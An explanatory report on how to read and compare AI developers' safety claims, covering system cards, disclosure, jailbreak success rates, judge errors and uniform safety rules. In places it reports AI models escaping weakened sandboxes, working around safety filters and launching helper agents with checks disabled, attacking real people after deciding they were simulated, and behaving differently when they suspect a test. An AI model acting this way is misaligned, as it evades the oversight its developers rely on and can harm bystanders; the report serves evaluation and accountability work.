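# Comparing AI developers' safety claims and setting the same safety rules for all of them

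## What developers claim about safety and who the frontier developers are

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish statements about how safe those systems are. A typical statement describes how a model could hurt people, what the company has done to prevent that, and why it considers the remaining danger acceptable. Some companies also claim to be safer than their rivals. Buyers, journalists and legislators have to decide how much to trust these statements. Legislators also have to decide whether a safety law should set the same requirements for every company.

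### The developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and analyse across many subjects. Examples include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, grades these three along with Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China. Whether all nine count as frontier developers depends on the definition, which differs from law to law.

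Frontier developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, reporting the tests they ran and the protections they added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than two hundred pages long and covers subjects ranging from weapons knowledge and hacking to the model's honesty and apparent welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has chapters on training data, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's use inside the company.

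The card is based on the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), it counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them even during development. Companies derive these thresholds from threat models, which describe who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources.

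An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave teams a research task on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and had graders score their reports. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, according to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

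A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from causing or assisting harm. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment training (teaching the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a closed environment), blocking and monitoring. Blocking can include redirecting a query to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it arranged for a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on certain risky topics.

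### Types of safety claim

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of a safety claim in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference. Their definition covers published assertions about the safety or controllability of a highly capable model, or about how well its developer has reduced the risk to society, if those assertions are likely to inform public governance, standards or purchasing. A statement qualifies based on its likely use, whatever its author intended, so a line in a launch announcement can count as readily as a finding in a system card.

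The examples below come from that paper, Anthropic's September system card and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post about GPT-6 Astra published two days before the model's release.

| Type of claim | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench" (a public set of harmful requests) | Vishwarupe and colleagues, as an illustration |
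| Red-team finding | We have found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. | Anthropic |
| Absence of a dangerous capability | Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing the rare experts whom a novel biological or chemical weapon would require. | Anthropic |
| Adequacy of safeguards | Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. | OpenAI |
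| Low remaining risk | The risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions is low. | Anthropic |

A red team is a group that attacks a model on purpose, and a jailbreak is a technique that gets past its safeguards. If a red team finds no jailbreaks, that is stronger evidence for the safeguards when the team has spent months on paid attacks than when it has spent a weekend.

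Developers vary in how strongly they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic attached "some uncertainty" to its judgement about weapons experts. Earlier in the year, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for the unreleased Astra. OpenAI was announcing that it would prepare as if Astra had reached that level, without claiming that the model was safe, and it later concluded that Astra had. Ratings can also differ between two models from the same release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

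A developer that concedes its model has a dangerous capability can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do harm, so it has to argue that its safeguards work. A claim that the remaining risk is low is broader, because it combines everything the developer believes about the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, the case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. A reader who doubts the claim about threat modelling has reason to doubt the overall risk estimate, even if the other claims are solid. The report also discusses why Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", which the company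 attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Descriptive and normative claims

"The model refused 94% of the prompts" is a descriptive claim, a result that anyone with the same prompts, model and scoring rules could check. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim, a judgment that the result is good enough for some purpose. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a rule for telling them apart in a research paper. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a threshold has or has not been crossed or that protections are adequate. By that rule, a refusal rate on its own is descriptive, but it becomes normative when someone uses it to justify a release. System cards accompany releases, so most of the safety figures in them end up supporting a normative claim.

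Developers often put a general safety claim next to a specific figure. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use" and reported that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Customers can use that percentage to estimate how often the safeguards will interrupt them, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through, which is what "safe" depends on.

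The normative claim needs more evidence, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts and each new attempt has an independent 6% chance of success. Someone who tries ten times then has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of getting through at least once. That may be tolerable for requests to write insults but not for requests to help make a pathogen, and the 94% figure doesn't show which case applies. The reader also needs to know whether the test prompts resemble what real offenders would try, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and how often the judge, frequently another AI model, scores answers wrongly. Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Panfilov and others in which models gave strategically dishonest answers that fooled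 every output-based jailbreak monitor the experimenters tried.

Developers must use judgement to decide whether even good measurements show that a model has crossed a safety threshold. In the bacteriophage exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have changed the conclusion, and described such assessments as "a function of vibes". He rejected outright Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI already speeds up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. He thinks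 most of these decisions are right, but objects that without a rule linking results to conclusions, outsiders cannot check the conclusions even when every number is accurate.

### The evidential inversion

In most of machine learning, the bigger the claim, the more its author is expected to let others rerun the work. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that frontier safety often reverses this, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". Their comparison starts with a result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Such a result has few consequences, and researchers can obtain the code, the trained model and the fixed set of test images. A pass rate on HarmBench matters more, but developers usually give only a summary figure. A red-team finding about weapons matters still more, and developers tend to describe it in prose without a protocol. The comparison ends with conclusions about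 risk to society as a whole, which can shape regulation but which outsiders can hardly trace to a method.

The paper cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100. The index found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions, a serious omission because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. The paper also examines the disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026, because it considers them the most cooperative available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own evaluation. But key passages of the risk assessment were blacked out, and no third party could reproduce the safety-relevant results.

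The argument has limits. The reproducibility ratings are Vishwarupe and colleagues' own judgements on five broad categories and are not based on a count of documents. Part of the pattern is also justified, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself help someone build one. The researchers accept this and propose confidential expert review for such material, with weaker claims where even that is impossible. A claim that outsiders cannot reproduce may still be true, so the inversion is best read as a reason to give such claims less weight. The more a claim is used to justify, the more it matters whether anyone besides the developer has examined the evidence, and Anthropic states that it ran most of its September evaluations in-house.

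### Claims about a model, a product and a company

A model is the trained system, and a product is that model plus the filters, instructions and access rules around it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved. The claims that the model has dangerous knowledge and that Fable is safe for the public can therefore both be true. Safety can also depend on where a product is used. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its own website, claude.ai, where every conversation includes a standing set of safety instructions.

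A model may answer harmful requests that the finished product refuses. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several configurations of the same underlying model before its release in November. With the external biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. A claim that "Astra refuses" would therefore have been true only of the product with its safeguards. SecureBio reported the weakness, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. The difference matters in practice because a model that refuses unaided still offers some protection if an attacker gets past the filters.

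Claims about a company concern its policies, governance and record. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its index, a C+, after a panel considered matters including whistleblower protection and military contracts. The grade is little help in predicting whether Fable would withstand a particular jailbreak. A well-protected product is also weak evidence that its developer would delay the next one if tests went badly.

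### Why the question became pressing, and two meanings of "uniform"

Developers now sell the public models whose capabilities they themselves call dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry and to switch on the matching safeguards (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Fourteen months later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), the company announced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its June release, citing national security. Laws have also come to rely on what developers write about themselves.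 California's Senate Bill 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, including an account of how it sets its thresholds. A regulator working under such a law starts from the company's own text, so it has little to enforce if that text is vague.

The word "uniform" causes confusion in debates about laws such as Senate Bill 53 because it can refer to developers or to US states. The bill requires every company in the class it covers to publish a framework, but it is Californian law, and another state may require more, less or nothing. People who call for a "uniform national standard" usually want one rule for the whole country, while those who ask whether a small laboratory should face the same duties as OpenAI are thinking about uniformity across developers. Lawyers could describe this second question as a choice between a uniform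 obligation, with the same content for every frontier developer, and a tiered obligation, which grows with a developer's size or its models' capability. Either could exist in a single state or nationwide. For example, a federal statute that replaced all state laws and bound only the largest companies would be uniform across states but not across developers.

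## Finding the claim and its evidence in a developer's documents

Most people see safety claims in shortened form. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, summarised one result as "a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". The summary includes no model for comparison, so nobody could confirm or refute it as it stands. To make the claim checkable, a reader can use the system card to fill in a record with eight entries.

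### The claim record

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name, the snapshot tested and the safeguards in place |
| Property | The behaviour or ability measured, as the developer defines it |
| Threat model | Who might cause which harm, and how |
| Comparator | The model or person that "fewer", "safer" or "comparable" refers to |
| Test | The tasks, the number of attempts and the method of grading |
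| Result | The figure, what it is a percentage of, and its margin of error |
| Tester | Who ran the test, on what terms and with what access |
| Withheld | What the developer left out or blacked out, and its reason |

A reviewer can start by copying the claim word for word, with its page number. An executive summary often gives only the conclusion, so the reviewer also needs the chapter that describes the test. The company's risk report or safety framework may fill some of the remaining gaps. The reviewer can mark any details missing from all three as "not stated", then reword the claim to cover only what the record supports.

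A model's name doesn't identify which version the company tested. Anthropic saves snapshots at different points in training and makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. Anthropic used final snapshots for its September card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless it noted otherwise, but the card is inconsistent about safeguards. The executive summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, while the introduction says it has none. Outside testers may also see an earlier version than customers do. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and a later METR report lists the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early".

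The same entry should list the safeguards in place. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious requests to software agents less often than any other model it evaluated. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the result applies to the model, not the product.

The evidence may also measure a different property from the one claimed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The number of blocks would fall if the filters stopped fewer harmless requests or if they let more harmful ones through. To check the robustness claim, a reader needs a different measurement, such as how often skilled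 attackers got past each set of filters.

Percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds during one job, so the share of jobs affected could be much higher.

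When a developer compares one model's safeguards to another's, the reader may need another document to check the claim. Anthropic described the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1, and it now describes Fable 5.2's in much the same way. To find out how robust those safeguards on Fable 5.1 were, a reader has to look in the September card's section on robustness testing. For other developers' models, Anthropic generally took figures from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. Figures in the same row of a table may therefore come from tests run under different conditions.

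### Two claims worked through

The evidence for the sandbox claim is how often each model, placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5 in 39%. According to Mowshowitz, whose review follows the system card's numbering, the details are in section 6.5.1 of the card.

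The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, contains a claim that can be treated the same way, although it concerns much older models. OpenAI had built a monitor, a separate model that reads conversations and blocks those that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company tested it on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe after about a thousand hours of work, and calculated that it would have blocked 98.7% of them.

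| Entry | Anthropic's sandbox claim | OpenAI's monitor claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5.2 (check section 6.5.1 for the snapshot and safeguards) | o3 and o4-mini, with the monitor added |
| Property | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Share of unsafe conversations blocked |
| Threat model | A model exceeding its permissions | A person seeking help with a biological weapon |
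| Comparator | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5, both made by Anthropic | None |
| Test | Scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox | Simulated blocking of recorded conversations |
| Result | 3.1%, against 3.3% and 39% (the margin of error depends on the number of scenarios) | 305 of 309, or 98.7% |
| Tester | Anthropic | OpenAI, using conversations from red-teamers |
| Withheld | An estimate of how awareness of being tested affects behaviour | The conversations themselves |

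Anthropic put the sandbox test in its alignment chapter, which covers what the model does on its own initiative, rather than in its cybersecurity chapter, which covers what the model could do for an attacker. Because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, the test mainly measures whether the model exploits a weakness. A model that scores well could still be capable of breaking out of a strong sandbox. Anthropic also designed the scenarios to encourage the model to overstep its permissions, so the result does not mean that Mythos 5.2 does so in 3.1% of customers' sessions.

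How impressive "fewer sandbox escapes" is depends on which model is used for comparison. The new rate is less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's, a gap too large to be chance unless Anthropic ran very few scenarios. But it is practically the same as Opus 5.5's. If Anthropic had run a thousand scenarios on each model, the difference would be two scenarios. Anthropic had published the card for Opus 5.5 on September 22, so it already had a model with a rate this low. The three figures also leave out Mythos 5.1, the direct predecessor, so they don't show when the Mythos line improved.

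All three models are Anthropic's, so the figures don't show how often a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would leave the same sandbox. A journalist couldn't use them to support the claim that "Claude escapes less often than ChatGPT." METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 doesn't provide that comparison either, because its agreement with Anthropic covered the model's ability to do AI research. Section 6.5.7 of the card, which Mowshowitz lists as covering testing by the UK AI Security Institute, is a better place to look for outside evidence about the model's conduct.

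Evaluation awareness makes the 3.1% harder to interpret. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 voices suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The card also reports a separate automated audit in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. That activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

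The 3.1% could be too low or too high. It would be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which the model seems to have behaved worse because it thought it was in a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated replays, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and attacked them. If Mythos 5.2 ever takes outside files because it thinks nothing is real, the test could overstate how often it would do so at work. The 43% can't be used to correct the sandbox figure, because it comes from a different set of transcripts.

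The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. In Anthropic's own tests in a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files far less often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 5.5. Anyone relying on that claim should also look for incidents outside the formal test. In the September card, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

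Readers can calculate more from OpenAI's monitor claim. The monitor missed four of 309 conversations, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 96.7% to 99.6% for the share blocked, if the conversations are treated as a random sample of unsafe ones. But red-teamers produced them, so the sample isn't random and leaves out attacks that nobody on the team thought of. OpenAI also acknowledged that the simulation left out attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring to catch them. The result therefore shows that the monitor recognised most of a difficult set of known attacks, but a persistent attacker might do considerably better.

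Like Anthropic's claim, this one includes no comparison with rivals. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's current safeguards. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards are adequate for release specifies a product and a property, but includes no test, result or comparison. A reader would have to find those elsewhere in OpenAI's documents before giving the statement as much weight as the older, narrower claim.

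### What reporting standards ask for

Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct so much if developers reported their tests in a standard form. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM* (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies advised on it. A developer following STREAM explains how a test relates to a threat, how it built and graded the test, and how it drew out the model's full ability. It also reports the model's scores alongside a human baseline and explains how it interpreted them.

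A developer that explained its interpretation properly would tell readers which score would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz found this information missing from Anthropic's biology assessment of Mythos 5.2. A developer could fill in every part of the STREAM template for a poor test, such as one that has little to do with how people make weapons, but the template does make such a weakness easier to spot.

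The Evaluation Cards project applies structured reporting on a much larger scale, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A reader who doubts a benchmark score can look there for other results and the conditions behind them. Cards built around benchmarks are less useful for a company's private tests, such as the sandbox scenarios, because nobody else can report a score on those tests.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *Audit Cards* to record who carried out an evaluation, its scope and methods, the access and resources the evaluators had, the integrity of the process and any review of the findings. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

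METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation shows why it is not enough to record that a model was "externally tested." METR disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement, used the model through an API (a connection for software) and relied on some information that Anthropic supplied. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The lack of payment removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could still have influenced the text through its edits. METR also pointed readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information, which is the better source on how far AI has automated research at Anthropic.

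Two surveys measure how much developers disclose. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies were least open about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used their models after release.

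The index measures disclosure, and a company can disclose a great deal about an unsafe model, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are safer than xAI's. It does show that a commercial developer can answer nearly all of the questions, which weakens the argument that such openness is impractical.

Developers disclose less about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. For 23, they found no information about third-party testing. Some of these agents run on models that have system cards, but those cards may not cover the tools and permissions that the agent adds. For such a product, most entries in the claim record would be "not stated". A buyer would have no evidence to weigh, even though the developer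 may have run the tests.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues divide supporting material into three disclosure tiers. Anyone can examine public material. Controlled material goes only to vetted reviewers, who examine it in confidence. Restricted material is too sensitive to share even on those terms. They add a rule that developers must narrow a claim until the evidence others can inspect supports it.

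Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. If it publishes the test and the results, critics can argue about whether the test justifies such a broad claim. If it shows the test only to vetted biologists, it should name them or their institution and claim no more than they confirmed. If nobody outside the company can see the test, the developer can still report that its staff found no such ability in the tests they ran, but it shouldn't present that as an established fact about the model, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as one.

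Publishing the details of a test can help people do harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this objection for weapons tests, but it applies to other tests too. People can use a published jailbreak that still works to misuse a model, and a description of a real sandbox's weak point could help a person or a model exploit it. Publication can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well by remembering the answers.

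These are good reasons to withhold the questions, the answers and the successful attacks, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest of the record. Nobody can build a weapon from the number of test questions, the margin of error, the name of the snapshot or the terms on which an outside group was hired. In the sandbox example, Anthropic could keep any dangerous technique secret and still publish the number of scenarios, the share of them in which the model suspected a test, and the rules for counting an escape. OpenAI published the number of conversations and the hours of red-teaming behind its biological monitor without releasing the conversations.

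When a company decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish, it is harder for readers to tell whether a redaction hides a hazardous protocol or an embarrassing result. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on the scope of its redactions, which at least gives readers a policy to hold the company to. A stronger check is for an outside reviewer to read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. That check depends on the reviewer's independence, which is a problem for any system of outside audits. Without such a reviewer, readers should treat redacted passages as missing evidence, even if the reason for hiding them is sound.

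## Checking whether two safety measurements can be compared

Even a complete claim record for each of two models doesn't show which one is safer. An attack success rate, for example, is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. If the records give rates of 5% and 20%, the model with the lower rate may not be safer, because the developers may have sent different requests, allowed different numbers of attempts or disagreed about which answers are harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such rates can support a claim that one system is safer. It uses jailbreaks as its example, but most of the reasoning applies to any safety test that produces a percentage.

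### What an attack success rate estimates

The researchers imagine a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better also assumes that other patients would fare similarly, and that three-year survival is the right way to judge a treatment, regardless of its side effects and cost.

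A developer makes similar assumptions when it cites an attack success rate as evidence of safety. The rate comes from one set of requests, and the developer uses it to estimate the probability that attacks of this kind succeed in general. Statisticians call the quantity they are trying to estimate an estimand. In a jailbreak test, three choices define it:

- The success criteria determine which answers count as harmful.
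- The distribution of harmful requests describes what attackers ask for and how often.
- The attack conditions cover what attackers have to work with, such as the number of attempts and their access to the model.

With one attempt per request, the quantity to estimate is α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], where P is a request drawn at random from the distribution, R is the model's response under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 when the response meets the success criteria. Testers can't observe α directly, so they estimate it with a fixed list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge, often another AI model, in place of the ideal criteria.

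Two rates can support a claim about relative safety if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates are meant to measure (their estimands). A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A precise definition isn't enough, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a tester could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

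### Repeated attempts and model settings

The "attack success rate" in a study is usually the share of goals that an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. If a tester tries 50 versions of a request for a phishing website and one works, researchers may count that as one success out of one.

Two tests of the same model can give very different results if they allow different numbers of attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a test with one attempt per request would report a rate of about 2%. A test with 50 attempts per request would report about 64%, because the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. Both figures are correct, but the first is relevant to a user who asks once and gives up, while the second is relevant to an attacker who uses a script to keep trying. A developer that published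 the single-attempt rate for its own model and the 50-attempt rate for a rival's identical model would make the rival's look about 32 times worse.

Readers can't always use this formula to convert one kind of rate into the other. Suppose another model also averages 2%, but it always answers the same 2 requests out of 100 and never answers the other 98. Its rate would still be 2% after 50 attempts at each request. The two models would score the same on a single attempt, and only a test with repeated attempts would show the difference between them.

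Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published study of jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches over 500 steps for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and Huang and colleagues used the final string to generate one response per request. With their own method, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. Even if each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore reflect the number of responses more than the quality of the method. A fairer comparison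 would have tried 392 of the 500 strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

The researchers then ran their own experiment to test whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. One setting, temperature, controls how often a model picks less likely words. They sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 Chat and collected 49 responses to each request under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and a small chance was often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

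Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but tried the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, those single tries succeeded 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison is approximate. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models would probably give different percentages, but repeated attempts can raise the success rate on any model whose answers vary.

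Readers can seldom find out which settings a test used. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Published reports omitted the temperature for 93.9% of them and the maximum response length for 95.6%. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, not just safety tests. They suggest that a reader who compares scores from two documents could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

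### Errors in test requests and judging

Two rates meant to measure comparable quantities can still mislead if a test measures them badly, for instance by treating harmless requests as harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts about political activities and judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Attacks in this category had succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that is weak evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. A model that refused every prompt on such a list would look safer than one that answered the harmless ones, although it might only be less useful.

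Judges also make mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per request, a tester should expect this result on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The next illustrative example applies the formula to two models whose answers the judge scores with different accuracy.

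| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 5% | 8% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Calculation | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 | 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.92 |
| Observed rate | 14% | 7.4% |

Model B is more harmful than Model A, yet its observed rate is about half as high. About two-thirds of the answers flagged for Model A are false alarms. When harmful answers are rare, even a modest false-positive rate has a large effect, because it applies to the harmless answers, which are far more common.

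Even when the same judge scores both models, it can make different errors on each because models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that AI judges favour their own outputs. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, two models are truly harmful half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on each.

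If testers know the judge's error rates for each model, they can reverse the formula: true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate). For Model A this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 5%. Small errors in the assumed error rates can change the result substantially. If the tester believed the false-positive rate was 0.12, the estimate would fall to about 2.6%. People therefore need to check many answers from each model by hand, including answers that the judge did not flag.

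The method used to score answers can also change a study's conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the framing of a harmful request affected how often 35 openly available models complied. Only 1 of 140 effects was statistically significant when the researchers scored the answers with a keyword rule, compared with 21 when they used an AI judge.

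AI judges can also be wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants would sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage, but people reviewed some of the flagged runs and found that all the ones they checked were false alarms.

Judges can miss cases too. The UK AI Security Institute checked its automated cheating detector against examples that people had identified, and treats the detected rates as lower bounds. If one model has a lower bound of 3% and another has 6%, the first may still cheat more often.

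### What a test with no failures shows

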